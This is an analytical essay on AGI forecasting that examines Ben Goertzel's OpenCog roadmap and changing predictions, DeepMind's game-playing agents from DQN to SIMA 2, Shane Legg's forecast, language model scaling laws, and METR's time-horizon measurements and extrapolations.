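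OpenPsi, OpenCog's system for emotion and motivation, is a small component that illustrates how far the work had fallen behind. Under the wiki plan, the developers were to complete OpenPsi by July 2011. According to the notice on the obsolete code, OpenPsi mixes two unrelated ideas, a planner and a model of human psychology, and separating them is a task for the future.

### How much the missing money explains

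In a 2020 interview summarised in Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?*, Goertzel named a lack of funding and unsuitable computing infrastructure as the main obstacles. He had already raised funding in 2008, when he wrote that, as far as he could recall, he had always forecast what adequate funding could achieve. He said that Webmind, his late-1990s company, had briefly been well funded, but that Novamente and OpenCog never had been.

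But the early dates in the 2011 roadmap mostly did not depend on new money. Its developers had already planned for a small staff, and said some of the work could start earlier with more funding. The wiki plan listed most milestones for 2011 and 2012 as achievable on current funding, except in computer vision and language, where the developers hoped to hire people through a fundraising drive. A failed drive could explain why the game character saw or spoke badly, but not why OpenPsi was unfinished or why PLN and MOSES did not learn from each other.

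The project also kept its main team in those years. Goertzel and Yu had six programmers in Hong Kong in 2011, and a Hong Kong government grant paid for six junior staff in 2013 and 2014. OpenCog had roughly the team its planners had expected for the first two stages of the roadmap.

Goertzel's explanation is stronger if it is about the kind of money rather than the amount, since sponsors and customers steered much of the work towards their own needs. In February 2013 he described the Hong Kong team as an "underfunded-but-operational student research lab" whose members spent some of their time managing the computer network. He thought two experienced staff, a part-time administrator and better facilities would roughly double its productivity.

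Low productivity can explain only part of the gap between the roadmap and Goertzel's later estimate. If the roadmap had assumed a team twice as productive as the real one, the real team would have needed four years for the first stage instead of two, and would have reached the toddler milestone at the end of 2014. In December 2013 it should have been three-quarters of the way there. Yet Goertzel then estimated that a similar milestone was five years away, even with far more people.

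In the December 2013 proposal, he asked for 80 scientists and engineers for eight years, or 640 person-years of work, and expected human-level AGI at the end. That would have been the end of 2021, the same as the latest date in the roadmap. The six people in Hong Kong would have supplied 66 person-years between the start of 2011 and the end of 2021. To reach 640, other contributors, such as Novamente and Xiamen University, would have had to supply nearly nine times as much. The roadmap either badly underestimated the work or assumed a much larger project in its later years.

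Goertzel and Yu probably did count on one. They hoped that a convincing toddler would be a "Sputnik of AGI" and persuade companies and governments to pay for the rest. If so, the shortage of money after 2014 was partly a result of the missed first milestone. Goertzel's explanation accounts for little of what went wrong in the first four years. It is more plausible for the years after 2014, when a team this small had no realistic chance of building an artificial scientist.

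### Twenty years of forecasts

Goertzel gave many dates besides the one in the roadmap. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The singularity is the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and begin to transform the world very quickly. In 2008 he wrote that a human-level AGI based on OpenCogPrime was reasonably likely within three to ten years. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he told a conference in 2009 that only seven of the ten years were left, but added that he had meant ten years "if we really tried".

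Robitzski reports in *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* that Goertzel said at a 2018 conference in Prague that he believed human-level AI was less than ten years away. Of the attendees who answered a poll there, 37% also expected it within ten years. In a light-hearted final round, Goertzel predicted 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, and promised to delay AGI until then for the party.

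In the 2020 interview, Goertzel thought it fairly likely that his own project could reach human-level AGI in five to seven years with reasonable funding, and that the world would get there in five to twenty. Al-Sibai's *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts* reports that at a 2024 summit in Panama he estimated three to eight years, most likely 2029 or 2030. In May 2026, in Shapira's interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he still considered 2029 a good estimate but allowed for 2027 or 2032.

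The last column below shows how many years later the target moved for each year between a forecast and the one in the previous row, using the latest year in each target range. A value of 1 means the predicted wait for AGI stayed the same.

| Made in | Forecast | Condition | Target | Years moved per year elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 10 years | "If we really try" | 2016 | – |
| 2008 | 3 to 10 years | Adequate funding for OpenCogPrime | 2011–2018 | +1.0 |
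| 2018 | Under 10 years | None stated | By 2028 | +1.0 |
| 2020 | 5 to 7 years | Reasonable funding for Hyperon | 2025–2027 | −0.5 |
| 2024 | 3 to 8 years | None stated | 2027–2032 | +1.25 |
| 2026 | About 3 years | None stated | 2027–2032, probably 2029 | 0 |

Between 2006 and 2024, Goertzel's latest target year for AGI moved later by 16 years, or about 0.9 years per calendar year. In 2006, 2008 and 2018, he said AGI was at most ten years away.

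The apparent improvement in 2020 arises because the forecast in that row is conditional on funding and those in the neighbouring rows are not. The three forecasts that depend on effort or money have latest years of 2016, 2018 and 2027, so the latest year moved later by about 0.8 years per calendar year. The broader forecast from 2020 ran to 2040, and the latest date in that series had come eight years closer by 2024.

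Goertzel's predicted dates for AGI stopped moving later in about 2024. At that time he thought 2029 or 2030 most likely, and in 2026 he gave 2029. He was briefly more optimistic in June 2025, when Wilser's *A Conversation with the AI Pioneer Who Coined ‘AGI’* (2025) reported his prediction that AGI could arrive within one to three years. By January 2026, in Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*, he considered human-level AGI that year possible but not probable.

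A target that holds for two years does not prove much. His earlier target stayed at 2016 between the talks of 2006 and 2009, before OpenCog's roadmap moved it to about 2020. But AI itself was changing in the 2020s, when language models had begun to write essays and computer code and large companies were spending heavily on AGI.

Goertzel's reasons changed too. In 2008 he based his estimate on the OpenCogPrime design, but in the 2026 interview he relied mainly on Kurzweil's extrapolation, which Friedenbach had also cited. According to this argument, an ordinary computer would match a human brain's capability by 2029, and programmers would find ways to use it. Goertzel expected the solution to combine several methods, but said the date would fit Kurzweil's curve even if developers reached AGI by enlarging language models. He still thought his own group would get there first, though his date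 no longer depended on that.

When Shapira suggested that he had been about a decade too early, Goertzel answered that his forecast had depended on people really trying, and that the species "certainly didn't". He thought the people who controlled the money started trying only after they saw ChatGPT. If the ten years began when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they end in late 2032, so the conditional forecast of 2006 has not failed yet. However, the large companies are mostly using a different method from the one he had in mind.

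Goertzel also recalled agreeing with Kurzweil about 2029 when Kurzweil published the date in 2005. If he did, his forecast for a world that did not try especially hard may never have changed. The early dates would then be much easier to defend, because they would describe only what an all-out effort could achieve. But the 2011 roadmap does not fit this explanation well. The developers probably hoped for more money in the later years, but they said that extra funding could speed up the schedule, so they were not presenting 2021 as the result of an all-out effort.

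### Goertzel's own standard

In 2008 Goertzel said he would consider the work about equally worthwhile if his estimate turned out to be wrong by a factor of five. If it were wrong by a factor of ten, he would seriously consider working on brain scanning, quantum computers or a completely different AGI design.

| 2008 estimate | Five times as long | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2023 | 2038 |
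| 10 years | 2058 | 2108 |

Eighteen years have passed, which is six times his shortest estimate but less than twice his longest, so by his own standard he has no reason to stop yet. If he counts from the longer figure, he will have no reason to stop until 2108.

The standard makes sense for someone deciding whether to keep building. Goertzel values AGI so highly that he would work on it for 50 years as readily as for ten. But the standard is far too loose for people who want to use his dates. Friedenbach, relying partly on the opinions of OpenCog's developers, estimated that AGI was ten to twenty years away and wanted safety researchers to change their plans accordingly. Five times that estimate would be 50 to 100 years, which would call for quite different plans.

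### What the delays imply about the design

A missed date is only weak evidence against a design, because engineers often misjudge how long it takes to build things that eventually work. Goertzel would have missed his targets in much the same way whether CogPrime was sound but needed 50 years of work or could never have worked.

The intermediate milestones are more informative. If the design was sound, PLN and MOSES should have begun to solve problems together that neither could solve alone, at least in experiments small enough for six people to run. The developers planned to connect the two by the end of 2012. Five years later, Goertzel was still describing the benefits of connecting them as possibilities, and the project's maintainers eventually abandoned the original versions of both. This is moderate evidence against CogPrime, though it would be stronger if the team had run proper comparisons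 and the combination had failed them.

In 2013 Goertzel wrote that "we have the tools and the knowledge", and in 2018 that researchers probably already had the core algorithms and needed to connect them differently. In 2026 he still believed that the necessary ideas existed and that the main task was to integrate them. Friedenbach had argued the same in 2014. If only integration was missing all that time, it was much harder than either had allowed for, and neither had a good basis for estimating how long it would take. Goertzel also conceded in the 2026 interview that some of the learning algorithms needed improvement. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, and he did not think larger computers alone would fix this.

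Even if AGI arrives in 2029, CogPrime may have contributed little to it. Goertzel now thinks a language model could serve as an "amazing knowledge oracle" for an AGI whose central reasoning happens elsewhere. If such a system reached human level, its developers would have to test the language model alone on the same problems to find out how much the rest of the design had added.

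## Game-playing systems at Google DeepMind

Friedenbach also based his forecast on work at Google and a few start-ups that was making narrow AI more general. He named no system, but the most striking example at the time came from DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010. In December 2013 its researchers reported that one program could learn seven Atari games from screen pixels, and Google bought the company the next month. Friedenbach may also have meant Google's neural networks for recognising speech and images, or start-ups such as Vicarious, which worked on computer vision.

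Unlike OpenCog, which mostly had plans, DeepMind had measured results. A forecaster still had to decide what success at Atari games implied about AGI, and whether it implied a date for AGI's arrival.

### How a deep Q-network learns

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) called their program a deep Q-network (DQN) in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The program uses reinforcement learning, meaning it tries actions and receives rewards, here changes in the game's score. From this experience it learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually lead to, giving later rewards less weight. The estimate is usually written Q(s, a), where s is the situation and a is the action.

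The program shrinks the last four frames of the game to small grey images. It needs several frames because a single one would not show which way a ball is moving. The images go into a neural network, which uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to estimate how good each of the player's four to 18 possible moves is. The program usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but it makes some moves at random to find good ones whose estimates are too low.

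After each move, the program stores the situation, the move, the reward and the next situation. It then draws 32 stored experiences at random and compares each old estimate with a target:

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and "max" takes the highest estimate among the moves available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the game has ended, the target is r.

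In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 2.4. The program moves left and the ball breaks a brick, which earns a reward of 1. The best next move has an estimate of 2, and γ is 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the old estimate was 0.4 too low. The program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared error, (2.8 − 2.4)² = 0.16. If the adjustment closes a tenth of the gap, the new estimate is 2.44. The same weights produce the estimates for every screen, so the estimates for similar positions also change.

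Once the network has a high estimate for the position just before a brick breaks, its estimates for the moves that lead to that position start to rise too. The reward gradually raises the estimates for earlier and earlier moves.

The program learns from stored experiences drawn at random because consecutive frames are nearly identical. If it learned only from its latest moves, a temporary preference for moving left would fill its training with positions on the left of the screen, which could make its estimates unstable. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that DQN's performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind switched off the replay of stored experience.

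### Results on seven games, then on 49

Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and learning rule for all seven games. They changed only one setting, in Space Invaders, because the program had been skipping the frames that showed the lasers. The table compares DQN's average scores with those of an expert human after about two hours of play. In the last column, random play is 0% and the human score is 100%, a scale DeepMind used in 2015.

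| Game | Random play | DQN | Human | DQN on the 0–100% scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN did best in games that reward quick reactions. Mnih and colleagues thought the last three games were harder because they require a long-term strategy. DQN also needed far more practice than the human. It trained on 10 million frames for each game, which is at least 46 hours of play at the console's 60 frames per second.

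In February 2015, DeepMind published DQN's results on 49 games. According to Kumaran and Hassabis, DQN outperformed earlier learning methods in 43 of them and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level in more than half. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel at one side of the wall so that the ball knocked out the bricks from behind.

DQN failed completely at Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. Random moves almost never get that far. Without a first reward, every target in the update rule is close to zero and the network has nothing to learn from. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) reports that a later variant of DQN reached human level in 35 of the 49 games, but that some Atari games remained that no published method could learn at all.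 The paper's remedy was to start the program from points that a human player had already reached.

DQN may also have succeeded partly because its design suited the games. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, built some of the assumptions in DQN's network into much simpler programs that did not use deep learning, and got competitive scores. One assumption was that an object is the same object wherever it appears on the screen, which holds for most Atari games but would help little in learning a subject such as tax law.

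### General methods and general agents

DeepMind trained a new network from random weights for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well. The Pong network started with nothing learned from Breakout, even though both games consist of hitting a ball with a paddle.

The learning method was therefore general, at least across Atari games, but each trained agent was narrow. The method's success on many games doesn't mean that any one agent could play them all.

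Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN a "general purpose learning agent", which is true of the method. That description also comes close to Friedenbach's definition of AGI, which required only the ability to become good at tasks, but he expected his seed AI to build on what it had already learned. DQN could not, because what it learned in one game did not help it in the next. It also needed an automatic score to learn from, and most intellectual work has no such score.

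### AlphaZero and MuZero

For several years DeepMind mainly extended the range of its methods. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, given the rules but no examples of good play. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search then plays out possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. The search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone, so the program trains the network to imitate the search and to predict who won, which improves later searches.

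In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, two draws and eight losses. It won 60 of 100 games of Go against an earlier DeepMind program. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but DeepMind used more than 5,000 specialised chips, and the same training would have taken over two years on one chip.

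Silver and colleagues at DeepMind used the same settings for all three games, apart from the amount of randomness in the search. But they "trained a separate instance" for each game, so the one trained on chess could not play Go.

MuZero, from 2019, did not need the rules programmed into its search. It converts the board or screen into an internal summary and learns to predict how each action will change that summary, what reward will follow and who is likely to win. It then searches through these predictions instead of real positions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set records on Atari games. In 2020, another DeepMind system, Agent57, succeeded in all 57 games of the standard Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge.

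In seven years the methods went from beating an expert in three games to mastering the whole set. Most trained agents still played a single game, with exceptions such as networks that learned many Atari games together. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) distinguished sharing a network design across tasks from sharing the weights, and noted that the best board-game systems shared only the design.

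### Gato

Reed and colleagues trained a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks, using the same set of about 1.2 billion weights for all of them. Gato can play Atari games, describe pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. It converts words, pieces of images, button presses and joint movements into a single sequence of numbers and learns to predict the next word or action. At the start of a task, it usually receives a recorded demonstration that shows which task to perform.

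Gato learned mainly by imitation. Its training data for games and simulated robots came from specialist programs that had each learned a single environment, so DeepMind needed a specialist for a game before Gato could learn that game.

Gato reached at least half of the specialist's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44 of 51. At that size, Gato's breadth made it a weaker player. Reed and colleagues compared three network sizes and found that larger ones did better after the same amount of training, as researchers had found for language models.

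Reed and colleagues tested transfer by leaving four tasks out of the training data. They then gave a smaller version of Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each task and compared it with networks that had less earlier training or none. Earlier training on all the remaining data helped most in two tasks that did not involve images, one of which was to swing up and balance a pole. In a third task, collecting apples in a 3D maze, training on similar mazes was enough. In the Atari game Boxing, a network that started from random weights did better than any of the pretrained ones, although Gato's training included dozens of other Atari games. The researchers suspected that Boxing looked too different from the rest of the data.

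Gato did better in a test on a real robot. In its training data, the robot had stacked only red blocks on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated ones, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded in one of 200 attempts. In 2022, then, knowledge could transfer between tasks, but not yet reliably.

### Agents in unfamiliar games

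The next large improvement came from starting with a model that already contained a lot of knowledge about the world. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) took Gemini, a model trained mostly on text and images, and trained it further on recordings of people playing 3D games. SIMA 2 takes the screen image and instructions in ordinary language as input, and it acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. The team tested it in games left out of this training, including Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in 2024.

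SIMA 2 succeeded at least once on 26 of 50 Minecraft tasks. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, which was not built on Gemini, completed only two. Human players who knew video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft completed about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks on their first attempt. The SIMA Team concluded that its agent was approaching the level of a human beginner, but warned against a direct comparison because people and agents failed for different reasons. People also learned a game's mechanics within two or three tasks, after which they were no longer beginners.

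SIMA 2 needed both Gemini's general knowledge and practice in games. Ordinary Gemini models completed only 3.2% or 7.0% of the tasks in the ten environments used for training, depending on the model's size. But the practice lowered the agent's scores on mathematics and science questions by 15% and 20% relative to the original Gemini model.

SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model suggests tasks, another scores the recorded attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trains on the results. In an experiment in the game ASKA with a fixed set of tasks, the agent improved over several rounds until it passed the threshold for success on the whole set. Generated worlds may eventually supply much more practice. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, DeepMind says that worlds made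 by its Genie 4 model could train agents like SIMA, though each stays consistent for at most two minutes.

Other developers report similar progress. *Odysseus* (2026) describes an agent trained on five levels of Super Mario Land that showed signs of generalising to the game's other levels and to another game, Super Mario Bros. But in the spring of 2026, models still performed below human level across a broad range of games. *GameWorld* (2026) introduced a test of 170 tasks in 34 games, on which models scored below both a novice and an expert human, according to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). The models often made progress towards a goal without reaching it.

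Agents come closer to human performance in text games that do not require fast reactions. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden and sometimes absurd rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. Players had five or ten attempts at each game to work out the rules. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, had an average peak score of 80.1. The best human reached 84.3, but the three best humans averaged 79.1. Over all attempts, the agent averaged 61.0 and the best human 53.5.

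DQN needed millions of frames to learn a game, so this is much faster. But Li and colleagues kept the agents' weights fixed, so everything the agents learned was in their records of earlier attempts. A version of Claude Opus 5 raised its score by 11.4 points between its early and late attempts when it could keep a full record, but its score fell by 5.1 points without one. Some agents also worked out a rule but used it badly. In a game about a haunted inn, one learned which rooms were safe for which guests, then failed to plan ahead and had no safe room left for a later arrival.

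### Shane Legg's forecast

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, published a forecast for AGI before the company existed. At the end of 2009, he wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He now gave a probability distribution in which the most likely year was still about 2025 and the average was 2028, with a 90% probability that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

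Legg expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^18 calculations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. From this, he concluded that computing power would probably no longer hold AGI back and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. His forecast for 10^18 was about two years early, since no machine on the official ranking passed that speed until 2022.

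He looked to the brain for the algorithms. Neuroscientists had found that it learns from rewards in a way that resembles reinforcement learning programs, which suggested that AGI designers could use the same approach. He thought the cortex, which builds abstract models of the world, would be much harder to understand. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something powerful enough to do the cortex's job.

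In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% sure of such a narrow range when equally qualified people disagreed. He gave the example of Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked gave estimates similar to his, though he admitted this was quite likely selection bias. He also doubted that Tenenbaum's field would help much with AGI. Legg's reply explained why he trusted his own view, but it didn't justify being 90% sure of such a narrow range.

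Legg has since distinguished between minimal and full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that minimal AGI means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, and would follow three to six years later. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says that in September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with the 50% figure and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived.

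Legg's 50% point in 2009 probably lay between 2025 and 2028. If "roughly human-level" meant minimal AGI, his forecast is now at most three years later. If he meant something closer to full AGI, the date is now about 2031 to 2034, which is three to nine years later. Either way, his forecast has changed much less than Goertzel's.

Legg published his date four years before the Atari paper, so he could not have based it on the game results. DQN supported part of his reasoning by showing that reinforcement learning worked well with a deep neural network. His guess about the cortex has less support, since SIMA 2 gets its general knowledge from a language model, a type of system not on his list of candidates.

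### Whether the results implied a date

A forecaster needs several measurements of something related to AGI to extrapolate a date for it. DeepMind's paper did not provide them in 2014. In its Breakout results, for example, two earlier learning methods averaged scores of 5.2 and 6, and DQN averaged 168. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have missed that jump, and a single jump does not show when the next will come.

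About 20 years earlier, a program called TD-Gammon had learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level. Researchers had less success when they tried the method on chess, Go and checkers, and many decided that backgammon was a special case. In 2014 it was unclear whether Atari games were also a special case.

Counting games would not have helped much either, because the count mostly reflects how many games DeepMind chose to test. It rose from seven to 49 in 14 months, and at the same rate would have reached 2,401 by mid-2017. A better measure would have been how much training on some games helped with a new one, but Mnih and colleagues did not report this. When Reed and colleagues tested it on Boxing more than eight years later, training on other games did not help at all.

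The Atari paper showed that one method could learn several quite different games from the screen alone. This gave forecasters some reason to shorten their estimates if they had assumed that engineers would have to design a separate program for every ability. But the result favoured learning methods in general and gave little support to CogPrime, which relied on many specialised parts.

Friedenbach was right that narrow systems were becoming more general. Agents that could do useful things in unfamiliar 3D games appeared about 11 years after his forecast, near the start of his 10-to-20-year window. But they depended on models trained mostly on text, and he could not have predicted from the Atari results when those models would arrive.

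## Language models and the growth of general ability with scale

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. In May 2020, six years after Friedenbach's forecast, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer quiz questions and do simple sums without being trained separately for any of these tasks. It used the same weights for every task, whereas DeepMind had needed a new network for each Atari game.

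### From predicting text to following instructions

The first stage of training is pre-training. Developers split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability, and repeats this on billions of tokens.

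The text supplies the right answers, so the method needs no game score or human labels. It also rewards many kinds of knowledge. Storing the fact helps a network continue "The capital of Portugal is", and being able to add helps it continue a worked sum.

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested it with few-shot prompting, in which the user writes a few solved examples before the new case. A prompt might list "bread, pão" and "cheese, queijo" and end with "milk", and a good continuation would be "leite". The weights do not change, so the network has to work out the task from the prompt. The table shows how often GPT-3 was right.

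| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 64% | 68% | 71% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 77% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 34% | 66% | 80% |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 4% | 14% | 26% |

It did badly on some other tests. When it judged whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it was right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing.

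GPT-3 also tended to continue a request instead of carrying it out. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce a list of similar requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) corrected this in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. They had people write good answers for the model to imitate, then rank the model's own answers. A second network learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the reward for reinforcement learning. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, in a similar way.

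### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Human rankings are slow to collect and can reward answers that merely sound right. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result instead. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and training makes the steps in the correct ones more likely. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was the company's first model to rely heavily on this kind of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes applying the method directly to a pre-trained model. The model's score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it learned to write longer solutions and recheck its own steps.

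Developers then turned these models into agents by connecting them to tools in a loop. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits one, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. It can use the test results to correct some of its mistakes, which a model that only writes text cannot do.

These methods work best where success is easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

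### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, training data and computing power. Researchers can predict part of its effect. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average prediction error on new text. The error for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A, B, α and β are constants that determine how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as N and D grow. The researchers estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

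For a model of GPT-3's size, N is 175 billion and D is 300 billion. The size term is 406.4/N^0.34 = 0.06 and the data term is 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.25, so L is about 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. Ten times as many weights would lower L only to 1.97, while ten times as much text would lower it to 1.88. An error of 2.00 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5%. Ten times the text would raise this to 15.2%, and unlimited weights and text would raise it to at most 18.5%.

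The formula implied that developers had been building models too large for their data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size trained with about the same computing power. The formula's constants are less certain than they look. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, refitted the formula in 2024 and estimated E at 1.82.

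Knowing every constant exactly would still not give a forecaster a date for AGI. One problem is that L averages over all tokens, and very few of them belong to any particular skill. Brown and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-weight model on the same amount of text as GPT-3, and it got two-digit sums right only about half the time. According to the formula, L falls by about 4% between the two sizes, from 2.09 to 2.00. A forecaster could not infer from that small, smooth change that the larger model would master two-digit addition and still fail at four digits. Skills with many steps can improve especially abruptly. If a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 82%.

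Nobody knows what value of L would correspond to AGI, or whether any does. The formula does not include time, so a forecaster has to predict separately how much computing power and text developers will use. It also covers only pre-training, and much of what made the models useful came from later stages of training. For example, the small model that people preferred to GPT-3 probably had a higher prediction error.

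According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in late 2026 on how this error had fallen in its own models over time and suggested using the figures to pace AI development. Such figures supply the dates that the formula lacks, but a forecaster still has to decide which level of error matters.

### METR's time horizon

The nonprofit METR measures what models can do rather than how well they predict text. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long those tasks take humans.

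METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of them and records how long the successful ones take. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

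p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

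Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons for several leading models:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure could be from 5 to 66 hours, because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its limit. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at about 16 hours, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Later estimates are indirect. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used an index of Anthropic's models to estimate 30 to 40 hours for the strongest ones.

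The estimated growth rate depends on where the trend starts. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it found that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives an October estimate of 129 days for models since 2023, with a likely range of 104 to 158.

In November METR published another update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reported that horizons for some kinds of work were still growing exponentially.

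### Extending the trend

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a model will have a horizon of a working month, or 160 hours. Starting from 12 hours, this takes log₂(160/12) = 3.7 doublings. At 129 days each, they take 482 days from February 2026 and end in June 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings and arrives in September 2028. The other two doubling times give different dates:

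| Doubling time | Fitted to models from | 160-hour horizon | 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2024 onwards | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 129 days | 2023 onwards | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | 2019 onwards | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The projected date also depends on the starting point. The 129-day trend would reach 160 hours in November 2027 if Claude Opus 4.6 really had a horizon of five hours, but would have reached that length in July 2026 if the model's horizon was 66 hours.

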